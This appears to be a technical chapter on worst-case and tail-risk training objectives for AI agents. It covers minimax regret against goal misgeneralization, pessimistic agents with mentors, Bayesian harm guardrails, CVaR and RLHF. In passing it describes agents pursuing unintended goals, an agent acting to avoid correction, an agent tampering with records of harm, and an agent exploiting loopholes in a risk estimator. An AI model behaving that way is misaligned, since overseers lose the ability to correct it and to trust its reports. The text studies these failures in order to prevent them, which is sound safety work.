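Taking the maximum over situations is useful in training because a rare situation may be the only one that shows what an agent is trying to do. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that remain competent in new situations but pursue a goal their designers did not intend. In its main example, a mouse searches a maze for cheese that is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so "go to the corner" earns almost as much reward as "go to the cheese". If the cheese is somewhere else after deployment, a mouse that has learned to go to the corner will still run there efficiently, even though the corner is empty.

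Each layout of the maze is a level. A level is ordinary if every policy that is ideal for reaching the corner is also ideal for reaching the cheese. It is revealing if some policy that is ideal for reaching the corner falls more than C short of the best possible return for reaching the cheese. The share of revealing levels is f in training and g in use, where g is larger than f.

Returns run from 0 to 1, and training may stop at any policy whose average return is within ε of the best. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if f is at most ε, at least one of these policies pursues the wrong goal perfectly in use and falls more than g × C short of the best return there. Their proof uses a mouse that always heads for the corner. It loses nothing in ordinary levels and at most 1 in each revealing level, so its average shortfall in training is at most f. With f = 0.01, ε = 0.01, C = 0.9 and g =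 1, this mouse is within 0.01 of the best return in training but more than 0.9 short in use.

The theorem shows only that training could stop at such a policy. What an agent learns also depends on which goal is easier to learn.

Their alternative is minimax expected regret, where training looks for the policy π with the smallest value of

max over levels θ of (best expected return in θ − expected return of π in θ)

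A mouse that ignores the cheese has a regret of more than 0.9 in some revealing level, and that level determines the mouse's score no matter how rare the level is. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that any policy within ε of the smallest achievable maximum regret has an average return within ε of the best for any mixture of levels it meets in use.

The proof assumes that the mouse can see the whole level. A single policy can then do the best thing in every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is 0. (Similarly, an agent that could recognise hard tasks could be bold on routine tasks and cautious on hard ones, and have no regret on either.) A policy whose regret is at most ε in its worst level can't have an average regret above ε over any mixture of levels. If the agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee weakens by the smallest achievable maximum regret, which was 30 units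 for the three policies in the table.

Both theorems use the same ε, but it is much harder to achieve in the second. A policy can get a near-perfect average by behaving well only in ordinary levels, but it must behave well in every level to get a near-perfect maximum regret. The second theorem describes what a successful policy would be like but does not show how to find one.

The guarantee also covers only the levels in the stated set. Developers must be able to train the agent in the levels that would reveal a wrong goal and reward it correctly there, though they don't have to know in advance which levels those are or which wrong goal the agent might learn. As the paper acknowledges, reward functions may be wrong in unusual situations. Minimax training would then push the agent to follow the mistaken reward.

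### Training against an adversary

Developers can't check every level, so some of them search for the maximum regret through a game called unsupervised environment design. A "teacher" program proposes levels where the agent has high regret, and the agent trains on them. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) explains that the agent can solve every solvable level if the rewards meet certain conditions and the game reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side can gain by changing its strategy alone.

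Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) describes exact regret as intractable in complex environments, where developers rely on rough substitutes. The project instead used learnability, a criterion that favours levels the agent sometimes solves but has not yet mastered.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared average-based and regret-based training in three grid worlds.

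| Grid world | Ordinary levels | Revealing levels | Share of revealing levels that average-based training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Cheese in the top-left corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Cheese and dish together | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | About 10% |

In Keys and Chests, the mouse earns rewards by opening chests, and each chest uses up a key. When keys are scarce, collecting every key is sensible. A mouse that has learned to value keys for their own sake will keep collecting them even when it has more than it can use.

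The researchers varied the share of revealing levels in the training mixture from 0.001% to 10%, with 0% and 100% for comparison, and tested the trained agents on 256 revealing levels. Average-based training drew levels at random from the mixture. Regret-based training stored levels with high estimated regret and reused them repeatedly. One regret-based method, prioritised level replay, could store only levels drawn from the mixture, while another, ACCEL, could also edit stored levels to make similar ones. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn an ordinary level into a revealing one.

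They also estimated regret in two ways. The practical estimate compared the agent's current return with the highest return it had achieved on that level. The idealised estimate compared it with the best possible return, which an algorithm could calculate because the worlds were so simple.

With too few revealing levels, average-based training produced agents that did well on ordinary levels but went to the corner or the dish in revealing ones. These agents were competent but had learned the wrong goal. Regret-based training usually worked with fewer revealing levels. In Cheese in the Corner, every regret-based method succeeded when revealing levels made up 1% of the mixture. ACCEL with the idealised estimate was robust in all three worlds at every share of revealing levels above zero, including 0.001%.

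Regret-based training worked because the store filled with revealing levels, so the agent saw them far more often than their share of the mixture. It roughly doubled the computing time, but running average-based training for longer was a poor substitute. In Cheese on a Dish, longer average-based training gradually corrected the agent's goal when 0.1% of levels were revealing. With smaller shares, 1.5 billion steps of it achieved less than most regret-based methods did in 200 million.

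How the agent perceived the maze also affected the results. In Cheese on a Dish, the agent's input represented the dish six times and the cheese once, which made the dish easier to learn about. When the researchers represented each once, even average-based training was fairly robust with few revealing levels. Regret-based training was much less sensitive to how many times each object was represented.

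In one case, Keys and Chests, ACCEL with the practical regret estimate did worse than average-based training. Chests are scarce in that world's revealing levels, so the agent rarely earns a high return there by luck, and the highest return it has achieved, which the estimate relies on, can be far below the best possible one. If the best possible return is 3, the agent now earns 1, and it has never earned more than 1.2, its regret is 2 but the estimate is 0.2, which makes the level look unimportant. The poor estimates harmed ACCEL more than they harmed prioritised level replay, apparently because ACCEL is more flexible.

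This failure is the most important result for advanced AI. An algorithm can work out the best possible return in a small maze, but nobody can do that for an agent that manages a company's software. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that more capable AI systems should also be more capable adversaries, and so better at finding or inventing the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal. Their experiments offer some support for this. When the training mixture contained no revealing levels, ACCEL still produced the intended behaviour if its edits could create them.

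### Why low returns are a poor guide

Under maximin value, the agent would train on the levels where it earns least, but some mazes are impossible. If walls cut off the cheese, every policy earns 0, so every policy's lowest return is 0 and a good mouse gets the same maximin score as one that ignores cheese. Regret avoids this problem because a mouse that fails in an impossible maze has a regret of 0.

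Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a more general version in an appendix: a policy can satisfy maximin value even if its return in an easy level only matches the best possible return in the hardest one. They also trained agents against an adversary that looked for levels with low returns. For most training mixtures in Cheese in the Corner, about 80% of the levels the adversary stored were unsolvable, compared with about 18% of ordinary levels. The agents failed even on ordinary levels, probably because they rarely received a reward to learn from.

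A worst case can therefore be useless because nothing the agent does would improve it. The same problem arises when the set contains hypotheses about values.

### When the goal itself is uncertain

The mouse's developers knew its true goal and were uncertain only about the level. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, Turner (2022) considered worst cases across possible goals, using normalised regret, which he calls proportional regret.

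Suppose the set of possible reward functions contains both a function R and its opposite, −R. The best policy under one is then the worst under the other. A policy with proportional regret x under R has proportional regret 1 − x under −R, and the larger of the two is at least one half. An agent that can't learn about the true reward therefore can't guarantee more than half of the attainable value. In Turner's simplest example, either of two states might be the good one, and the agent can do no better than alternate between them.

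Turner also shows that the result holds if the designer allows every possible assignment of rewards between two limits, as long as the agent has a real choice to make. The result therefore doesn't depend only on the case where a principal wants the exact opposite of R, which may seem far-fetched. Designers who refuse to rule out any values will get little guidance from the worst case.

Later correction can help. Suppose people can replace the agent's policy with the right one after t steps, and until then the agent can always return to its starting state within k steps. Turner proves that the worst-case proportional regret is then at most

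1 − γᵗ⁺ᵏ

where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.99, t = 10 and k = 5, this is about 14%. The proof needs the way back to stay open. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice before anyone corrects it, the correction may achieve nothing. Turner also describes this kind of perfect correction as optimistic, and an agent may act to avoid it.

### Keeping only plausible hypotheses

The usual fix is to take the worst case over only the hypotheses that the evidence leaves plausible. Suppose an agent is considering an action and has four theories about how the world works.

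| Theory | Probability given the evidence | Running total | Chance that the action causes harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 25% | 85% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 12% | 97% | 1% |
| 4 | 3% | 100% | 50% |

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, Cohen and Hutter (2020) designed an idealised agent that takes theories from the top of such a list until their total probability exceeds a chosen share, β. With β = 0.95 it would keep theories 1 to 3, and with β = 0.99 all four. It then follows the policy with the highest worst-case expected return across those theories. This is maximin value again, but it considers only a limited set of theories and averages over the outcomes under each.

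Such an agent avoids anything new, so Cohen and Hutter give it a mentor. The agent usually lets the mentor decide when it thinks the mentor's policy might do much better than its own pessimistic estimate. They prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of it asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than the mentor. For example, if choosing heads earns 1 unit, choosing tails earns half a unit and the mentor picks either with equal probability, the agent learns to choose heads more often than tails.

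Their main safety result is that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an unprecedented event, even if its designers didn't think of the event or wouldn't know how to describe it. The proof uses what might be called a doom theory, which matches the true theory exactly until the event occurs and then predicts zero reward forever, so no evidence can count against it before then. If β is high enough, the doom theory stays in the plausible set and makes causing the event look worthless, so the agent chooses something else or asks the mentor.

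Let w be the probability that the agent initially gives to the true theory, and let c be the probability of the doom theory divided by that of the true theory. The chance that the agent causes the event without the mentor is at most

(1 − β) / (c × w)

If w is 0.01 and c is 0.001, keeping this limit at 1% requires a β of 0.9999999, so the agent would have to guard against nearly everything it considers possible. Letting the mentor act first for a long time can help, because the agent gathers evidence for the true theory. If that raises w almost to 1, a β of 0.99999 is enough.

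The protection applies to any unprecedented event, good or bad. An agent this pessimistic could bring about a new cure for a disease, for example, only through the mentor. The theorem also stops applying to an event once it has happened, even if the mentor caused it. Cohen and Hutter cite Gaskett's 2003 work, in which planning for the worst possible return did more harm than good. A lower β makes their agent less extreme but reduces its protection.

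### A limit on the chance of harm

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, 2024) applied a similar idea to guardrails, which block an action if it is too likely to cause harm. They imagine a committee of wise people with different theories, one of whom is right, though nobody knows which. Averaging their estimates of the probability of harm could hide a correct warning from a minority. The highest estimate is a safe upper limit because it can't be lower than the correct one.

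To prevent far-fetched theories from determining the result, they keep a theory only if its probability is at least a fraction q of the running total, including the theory itself. Theory 3 in the table has a ratio of 0.12 / 0.97, or about 0.12, and theory 4 has a ratio of 0.03. A guardrail with q = 0.1 would drop theory 4 and put the chance of harm at 1%. With q = 0.02, it would keep theory 4 and put the chance at 50%. The probability-weighted average over all four theories is about 1.7%, which is higher than the 1% from q = 0.1, so a worst case over too small a set can be less cautious than an average.

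Bengio and colleagues prove that if q is less than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory always stays in the set. While it is in the set, the set's highest estimate of the chance of harm is at least as high as the true chance. If the true theory's initial probability is 0.001 and δ is 0.05, q must be below 0.00005. Designers can't easily check this condition, because they don't know which theory is true or what its initial probability was.

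The guardrails were tested on a game with ten possible actions. Each action had a different average reward, which the agent had to learn, and a reward above a certain threshold caused an explosion that ended the game. The agent therefore had to seek high rewards while avoiding those above the threshold. When q was close to 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so the agent seldom died but earned little. When q was close to 1, it blocked very little and the agent often died. For values in between, it performed much like a guardrail based on the average, and sometimes led to both more deaths and less reward.

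Overall figures for how often the guardrail overestimated risk were also misleading. When q was large, the guardrail overestimated the risk of most actions but usually underestimated the risk of actions with a 50% chance of causing an explosion, which were the most important ones to block.

Even a perfect estimate of the risk did not keep agents safe when the limit on each step was too loose. One guardrail used the true theory and allowed any action with up to a 10% chance of explosion, and many of its agents died. An agent that took a 10% risk on each of the game's 25 steps would have a 93% chance of dying.

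### If the truth is outside the set

The cut-off can remove the true theory. If theory 4 is correct and q is 0.1, the guardrail's estimate of the chance of harm is 1% when the real chance is 50%. The theorem limits how often this happens if q is small enough, but a smaller q also includes more theories, which leads to more false alarms.

The problem is worse if the true theory was never on the list, because then neither Cohen and Hutter's guarantee nor that of Bengio and colleagues applies. If the observations are independent, the agent's beliefs settle on whichever theories best predict the observations overall. Such a theory could predict everything that has happened so far almost perfectly and still be wrong about a catastrophe that has never happened. All the plausible theories might then wrongly predict that an action is safe, and nothing in the data would reveal the error.

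Cohen and Hutter propose starting with an enormous list, such as every theory that a computer program could approximate. The true theory is then very likely to be on the list, but no computer could carry out the calculations. A practical version would have to approximate them, and Bengio and colleagues suggest training neural networks to estimate the probabilities and search for cautious theories.

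A long list does have one important benefit, which is that it can discourage an agent from tampering with records of harm. "Harm has occurred" and "the system has recorded harm" make the same predictions as long as the recording system works, so no amount of ordinary data will separate them. An agent that settled on the second interpretation might tamper with the records. If q is small enough, both interpretations stay in the set, and an agent that must satisfy both has a reason not to tamper.

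That reasoning assumes accurate probabilities, and a neural network's estimates will contain errors. Bengio and colleagues list these errors as an open problem, along with the possibility that the agent learns to find loopholes in the risk estimator. An agent that searches widely for actions with high rewards and low estimated risks is likely to find some whose risks the estimator has missed.

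## Value at risk and conditional value at risk

Value at risk and conditional value at risk fall between expected regret, which counts every loss, and maximum loss, which counts only the largest. Both describe a chosen share of the worst outcomes, called the tail fraction α.

Value at risk (VaR) is the smallest loss that the agent has at most an α chance of exceeding. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, is the average loss in the worst α share of cases. If α is 1%, VaR is the smallest loss in the worst 1% of cases, and CVaR is the average loss in those cases. Acerbi and Tasche (2001), who make this comparison in *Expected Shortfall*, found it strange that financial risk managers mostly asked about the smallest loss.

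Take again the 100 tasks on which an agent loses nothing 90 times, 2 units nine times and 82 units once.

| Tail fraction | Worst tasks | VaR | CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82 and nine 2s | 0 | 10 |
| 5% | 82 and four 2s | 2 | 18 |
| 1% | 82 | 2 | 82 |

VaR at 1% is 2 because only one task in 100 lost more than that. It would still be 2 if the worst task had lost 82 million units.

A tail fraction of 2.5% would cover two and a half tasks. The exact method counts half of the third-worst loss, which gives (82 + 2 + 1) / 2.5 = 34. Acerbi and Tasche's estimate rounds down to two tasks, which gives 42. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues, 2026) rounds up to three, which gives about 29. The choice hardly matters in a large sample, but it can matter when the tail contains only a few observations. Many papers label CVaR with the confidence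 level, 1 − α, so their "95% CVaR" is the average of the worst 5%.

### The tail fraction decides between A and B

Suppose agent A loses 1 unit on a tenth of its tasks, and agent B loses 10,000 units on one task in a million. The worst 1% of A's outcomes are all losses of 1 unit, so A's CVaR at that level is 1. The worst 1% of B's outcomes are almost all tasks with no loss, which bring the average down to 0.000001 × 10,000 / 0.01 = 1, so B has the same CVaR as A.

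| Tail fraction | A's VaR | B's VaR | A's CVaR | B's CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10 |
| One in a million | 1 | 0 | 1 | 10,000 |

VaR never ranks B below A in this table, and B's VaR would be the same if its error destroyed the world.

CVaR does respond to B's error, by an amount that depends on the tail fraction α. When α = 1, the tail contains every outcome, so CVaR equals the mean loss (0.1 for A and 0.01 for B). As α approaches 0, CVaR approaches the maximum loss (1 for A and 10,000 for B). B looks better than A when α is above 1% and worse when it is below. The choice of α therefore determines which agent ranks better, yet 1% and 5% are common choices mainly by convention.

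Averaging every loss that is at least as large as VaR can understate CVaR. B's VaR at 1% is 0 and none of its losses are below 0, so this method includes every outcome and gives B's overall mean of 0.01 instead of 1. Acerbi and Tasche warn that it averages too many outcomes whenever several tie at the cut-off. Ties are normal for AI agents, since most of their tasks cause no loss.

### A formula that needs no sorting

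R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev showed in 2000 that CVaR is also the answer to a minimisation problem:

CVaR = the minimum, over all thresholds v, of v + (1/α) × E[(L − v)₊]

Here L is the loss, E is the average over outcomes, and (L − v)₊ is the amount by which the loss exceeds v, or 0 if it doesn't. One can think of v as money set aside in advance and 1/α as the price of each unit of loss that the money doesn't cover.

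For the 100 tasks with α = 5%, a threshold of 0 leaves an average excess of 1 unit, so the total is 0 + 1/0.05 = 20. With a threshold of 2, only the worst task exceeds the threshold, by 80 units. The average excess over all 100 tasks is then 0.8, and the total is 2 + 0.8/0.05 = 18. A threshold of 10 gives 10 + 0.72/0.05 = 24.4. The minimum is 18, the same as in the first table, and it occurs at v = 2, which is the VaR.

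Raising v by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and reduces the second by the same amount multiplied by (chance of a loss above v) / α. The sum therefore falls as long as the chance of a loss above v is greater than α, and it stops falling at the VaR.

The formula makes CVaR practical as a training objective because a developer can adjust the threshold and the policy together. Once the threshold is fixed, the objective is an ordinary average. Some developers now use this approach to fine-tune language models.

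However, ignoring losses below the threshold can have odd effects. Löhr and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts which of two things will happen, when the true probabilities are 80% and 20%. They score its predictions by log-loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. To minimise the average loss, the system should report 80% and 20%, but with a threshold of 0.5, it should report about 61% and 39%. A report of 61% already brings the loss on the likelier event down to 0.5, so going higher gains nothing and increases the loss if the unlikely event happens. A system trained this way is more cautious, but people can't treat its stated probabilities as accurate.

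### Why a 5% tail is a weak defence against rare disasters

Any threshold gives an upper limit on CVaR, because CVaR is the minimum over all of them. If losses are never negative, setting v = 0 gives

CVaR ≤ mean loss / α

A 5% CVaR can therefore be at most 20 times the mean, and a 1% CVaR at most 100 times. Suppose an agent is harmless except for a one-in-a-billion chance of losing a million units. Its mean loss is 0.001 and its 5% CVaR is 0.02. Agent A's 5% CVaR is 1, so A appears 50 times worse than an agent that could cause a disaster a million times the size of A's errors. CVaR would equal the full million-unit loss only if α were about one in a billion.

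When each agent's total chance of any loss is no more than α, CVaR equals the mean loss divided by α, so it ranks the agents in the same order as expected regret. A developer who replaces the mean with a 5% CVaR to catch one-in-a-million failures therefore does not change the ranking if each agent has at most a 5% chance of any loss.

CVaR is more useful for an agent that also makes frequent small errors. Suppose one agent has both A's failures and B's. Its mean loss is 0.11, and the rare disaster accounts for 9% of that. Its 1% CVaR is about 2, and the disaster accounts for half of that, because most of the small errors fall outside the worst 1% of cases. Training on the tail would therefore give the disaster more weight, but still only half of the total.

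### Robustness to a limited shift

CVaR is also the largest average loss that an adversary could produce by changing the probabilities of outcomes, if no outcome may become more than 1/α times as likely as before. This interpretation makes it attractive for AI. At α = 1%, the adversary could raise the probability of B's error 100-fold, to one in 10,000. The average loss would then be 1 unit, which is B's CVaR. The adversary could also make A fail every time, and A's average loss would then be 1 unit too.

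Sun, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out the general version in *Risk Minimization, Regret Minimization and Progressive Hedging Algorithms*, where each measure corresponds to a set of allowed changes to the probabilities. The mean allows none, the maximum allows any that keep impossible outcomes impossible, and CVaR allows those within the 1/α limit.

A low CVaR thus protects against a limited distribution shift. Williams and colleagues' calculator-hacking forecast was too low by a factor of about 21, which shows how large a realistic shift might be. If each case counts as a loss of 1 unit, the 5% CVaR would have been 20 times the forecast rate, just below the actual rate, and the 4% CVaR would have been 25 times the forecast rate. A tail fraction of 4% would have been unnecessarily pessimistic for most of their other forecasts, and nobody knew beforehand which forecast would be wrong.

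This protection does not cover kinds of failure that have zero probability in the test data, because making them 20 times more likely leaves their probability at zero. Löhr and colleagues similarly point out that when probabilities are estimated, the true distribution may lie outside the set of distributions that CVaR considers, and then the worst case within that set offers no protection.

To fix this, they start from several distributions instead of one. For each new case, their method finds similar examples in the training data and keeps every distribution that is plausible given those examples. The fewer similar examples there are, the wider the range it keeps. It then chooses the prediction with the smallest average excess over the threshold under the worst of these distributions. They report that this avoided catastrophic decisions in classification, under distribution shift and in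 reinforcement learning, with little loss of average performance. The method still needs a list of possible outcomes, which is easy to write for a medical classifier and much harder for an agent with access to a company's computers.

### CVaR of regret

The loss in these formulas can be regret, which connects CVaR with minimax regret. Routine tasks made up 90% of the total, and on these the cautious, balanced and bold policies had regrets of 80, 30 and 0. On hard tasks, their regrets were 0, 5 and 70.

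| Policy | Mean regret (α = 100%) | CVaR of regret, α = 50% | α = 20% | α = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 72 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Balanced | 27.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Bold | 7 | 14 | 35 | 70 |

The bold policy is best when α is above about 23%, and the balanced policy, which is the minimax regret choice, is best below that. The choice of reference matters as much here as it did for the maximum. If loss means falling short of what the principal would have without an agent, the cautious policy is best by 10% CVaR, as it was by maximin value.

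Bitar (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Regret Minimization*, worked out how much the CVaR of regret can rise if the assumed probabilities are wrong. Bitar's theorem allows probability to move to outcomes that were previously impossible, so it covers the gap in the reweighting interpretation. It limits the distance moved, averaged over the whole distribution, to r. For decisions whose costs are linear, and with no other restriction on where the probability can go,

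worst-case CVaR of regret = CVaR under the assumed probabilities + (r/α) × D

where D is the distance from the chosen decision to the farthest alternative. If r = 0.001 and D = 10, the extra term is 0.01 for expected regret, 1 for the 1% CVaR and 10 for the 0.1% CVaR. Looking further into the tail makes the measure more sensitive to disasters, but it also magnifies any error in the probabilities by the same factor of 1/α.

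The extra term also affects which decision is best. As r grows, Bitar's method tends to select decisions near the centre of the available options, where no alternative is very far away. Minimising worst-case cost instead of regret moves decisions towards zero, which often means doing as little as possible.

### Coherence

In the late 1990s, Philippe Artzner and colleagues listed the properties that a sensible measure of risk should have. They called a measure coherent if it met four conditions, which can be stated for losses as follows:

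- If one agent loses at least as much as another in every circumstance, its risk is at least as high.
- Multiplying every loss by a positive number multiplies the risk by the same number.
- Adding a fixed amount to every loss adds that amount to the risk.
- The risk of two systems together is no more than the sum of their separate risks. This is subadditivity.

Unlike CVaR, VaR isn't coherent, because it can break the last condition. Suppose two independent AI systems each have a 0.8% chance of losing 100 units. At α = 1%, each has a VaR of 0. The chance that at least one of them fails is 1 − 0.992² ≈ 1.6%, which is more than 1%, so the pair has a VaR of 100. A company that approved each system because its VaR was 0 would miss the combined risk. *Expected Shortfall as a Tool for Financial Risk Management* makes the same point with two bonds that never default together.

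Each system's CVaR is 0.8 / 0.01 = 80, and the pair's is about 101, well below the sum of 160. The pair's CVaR equals the sum only if the systems always fail together, as they might if both ran on the same model and shared a flaw. In that case the pair has a 0.8% chance of losing 200 units, so its CVaR is 160 but its VaR is 0. VaR therefore rates two systems that always fail together as safer than two that fail independently, a serious defect when many copies of one model are in use.

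Acerbi and Tasche refused to call VaR a risk measure and compared using it to measuring temperature with a barometer, although banks and regulators had adopted it as best practice.

Subadditivity gives only an upper limit on the CVaR of combined losses, and the limit can be very loose. The measured risk can therefore depend on whether an "outcome" is one task or a long run of tasks. The next table gives the 1% CVaR of total loss over runs of different lengths.

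| Tasks in the run | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1,000 | about 126 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | about 100,800 | about 44,300 |

The agents tie on a single task. Over 1,000 tasks B is eight times worse, since A's small errors nearly average out while B still has a 0.1% chance of a disaster. Over a million tasks A is worse, because its errors add up to about 100,000 units in almost every run and B's seldom exceed 40,000. B's VaR is 0 on each task but 40,000 units for the million tasks together, so a million zeros have combined into a large risk. (These totals assume that B could cause several disasters, each costing 10,000 units. If the first disaster could destroy everything, neither the assumption nor the totals would make sense.)

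### Choosing how much weight each part of the tail gets

CVaR treats every outcome inside the tail equally and ignores everything outside it. Spectral risk measures allow a more gradual choice. They are weighted averages of quantiles:

spectral risk = ∫ w(u) × VaR at u du, for u from 0 to 1

The weights w(u) can't be negative, must add up to 1, and can't be smaller for a worse quantile than for a better one. CVaR gives a weight of 1/α to each quantile in the tail and 0 to the rest. VaR gives all the weight to one quantile and none to the worse ones, which breaks the last rule.

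A mixture of the mean and one or more CVaRs is also spectral. If a developer gives 99.9% of the weight to the mean and 0.1% to the CVaR at one in a million, A scores about 0.1 and B about 10, so a tiny weight on the extreme tail is enough to reverse the ranking by expected regret. If the developer instead gives half the weight to the mean and half to the 1% CVaR, A scores 0.55 and B 0.505, which preserves that ranking. Spectral measures are more flexible than CVaR, but the developer has to choose a whole curve instead of one number, and ordinary experience provides the least evidence about the part of the curve that matters most for catastrophes.

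### A tail over what people value

The tail can cover hypotheses about the principal's values as well as the outcomes of tasks. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Niekum, 2017) presents an early method for this. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system watches somebody perform a task and infers the reward function they are trying to maximise. Many reward functions usually fit the same behaviour, so the method draws a large sample of them, with the likelier ones appearing more often. For each one, it calculates how far the system's policy would fall short of the best policy. It then takes a high quantile of these shortfalls, with a margin added because the sample is finite, as an upper bound on the VaR of the policy's regret.

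In tests of the method on 200 small grid worlds, the 5% bound after one demonstration was above the true regret about 98% of the time and exceeded it by 0.94 on average. An earlier theoretical bound exceeded the true regret by 143 and would have needed 23,146 demonstrations to do as well.

A driving simulation compared the VaR bound with a worst case over all reward functions. The demonstrator changed lanes at random but never hit another car or left the road.

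| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case bound on regret | 5% VaR bound on regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars and prefers the right-hand lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road but ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road and tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The worst-case bound ranked the safe policy last because it allowed for a demonstrator who cared only about lanes, and the safe policy differed most from the demonstration in lane use. The VaR bound ranked the policies correctly because it took into account that someone who cared only about lanes would be unlikely to avoid every collision. This is a good argument for using tail measures instead of maximum loss when the set of hypotheses is very broad.

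The bound depends on an assumption about how skilled the demonstrator is. In another test, the demonstrator acted at random 20% of the time. When the method assumed a nearly perfect demonstrator, it treated mistakes as evidence of what the demonstrator wanted, and its bounds were often too low.

Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) later used the idea in training, in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Their robot asked for help in the situation where its VaR was highest, and stopped asking once the VaR was below a chosen limit everywhere. For example, a person who puts a vase in the middle of a table might want it in the middle, above a cup, or anywhere on the table. The robot asks about the arrangements in which a wrong guess would be worst.

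Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, switched from VaR to CVaR because VaR ignores how bad the worst cases are and because finding the policy with the best VaR is NP-hard, so no efficient general method is known. Their method for CVaR needs only linear programming, which is fast. It maximises a weighted mixture of average return and CVaR over the possible reward functions. The weight can be set to make a self-driving car that meets an unknown object more cautious than a vacuum cleaner that meets an unfamiliar carpet. The method can also measure regret against the demonstrator. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) explains that an agent using this regret measure tends to copy the demonstrator where it is unsure what they value, and to improve on them where it is confident.

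These methods were limited to small problems, partly because sampling reward functions was slow. *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) made inference fast enough to learn from the raw pixels of Atari games, and used the remaining uncertainty to derive risk-sensitive policies. The rewards in Atari games are still far simpler than the values of a person or a company.

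### Pooled and nested tails

All of these methods average the outcomes under each reward function before measuring the tail. Combining the sources of chance in other ways can give very different results. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has the wrong goal. It loses 10 units on a tenth of its tasks if it has the right goal, and 100 units on half of them if it has the wrong one. The average loss is 5.9 units.

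| How the analyst combines goals and tasks | Result at α = 10% |
|---|---|
| CVaR over tasks for each goal, then the average over goals | 19 |
| Average over tasks for each goal, then CVaR over goals | 50 |
| One CVaR over goals and tasks pooled together | 55 |
| CVaR over tasks for each goal, then CVaR over goals (nested) | 100 |

Löhr and colleagues use the pooled version. They object to averaging separate CVaRs because a low tail risk for some patients could then offset a high one for others. *A Risk-Sensitive and Uncertainty-Aware Decision-Making and Control Framework* (2026), which covers self-driving cars, does average them. Its driving policy relies on the mean of several models' CVaR estimates, so a high estimate from one model counts for less if the others are lower, although the framework also measures separately how much the models differ.

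Besbes and Rieger (2026) analysed the difference between these versions for systems that learn from data in *How Risky Is Your Data-Driven Policy?*. The pooled CVaR is never lower than the average of the separate ones, but it can be higher or lower than the nested one. In their example, action X always loses 1 unit, while action Y loses 2 units with probability 1/4 and nothing otherwise. At α = 50%, both have a CVaR of 1, because the worst half of Y's outcomes is split equally between losses of 2 and 0.

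A learner now sees one past outcome, and chooses X if it was 2 and Y if it was 0. The learner's loss on the next outcome is 0 with probability 9/16, 1 with probability 4/16 and 2 with probability 3/16. The worst half of this pooled list contains all of the 2s and 1s but only a few of the 0s, so

pooled CVaR = (3 × 2 + 4 × 1 + 1 × 0) / 8 = 1.25

The nested CVaR is only 1, because the learner always picks an action whose own CVaR is 1. The learner never makes a bad choice, but uncertainty about which choice it will make raises its tail risk by a quarter. The average loss, by contrast, is the same whether or not the analyst pools the layers.

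The difference can be large. Besbes and Rieger compared learners with a decision-maker who knew the true probabilities. In their numerical examples, 74% to 97% of the learners' excess tail risk came from pooling, and the rest from choosing worse actions. Those examples involve choosing a single number, such as how much stock to order, so the percentages may not carry over to AI systems. But the same issue arises whenever a developer trains a model with some randomness and tests only the finished model, because the test can measure that model's tail risk but not the tail risk of the training process.

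The appropriate version depends on the decision. The pooled figure of 55 describes a single task by an agent whose goal nobody knows. Over a very long run, luck on individual tasks averages out but the goal stays the same, so the 10% CVaR of the average loss per task approaches 50. The nested figure of 100 describes a bad task by an agent with the wrong goal, and would be the relevant figure if one such task could do irreversible harm.

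## Training language models against the tail

CVaR can also be a training objective for language models. How much protection this gives depends on the tail fraction α and on how answers are assigned to the tail, which in practice is done with another trained model.

### Rewards, costs and the KL penalty

Most of these methods build on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which usually has three stages. Developers first train a language model on examples of good answers. People then compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. If the reward model gives two answers scores of r₁ and r₂, then

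predicted chance that people prefer the first answer = 1 / (1 + e^(r₂ − r₁))

A lead of 2 points therefore means a predicted 88% chance. In the third stage, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model so that its answers get higher scores.

A reward model is less reliable on text unlike the text it learned from, so developers also penalise the language model for moving away from a reference policy, usually the model from the first stage. The objective is to maximise

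average reward − β × KL

where β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(new probability / reference probability) over the new model's answers. An answer that has become ten times as likely contributes log 10, or about 2.3, whenever the new model gives it.

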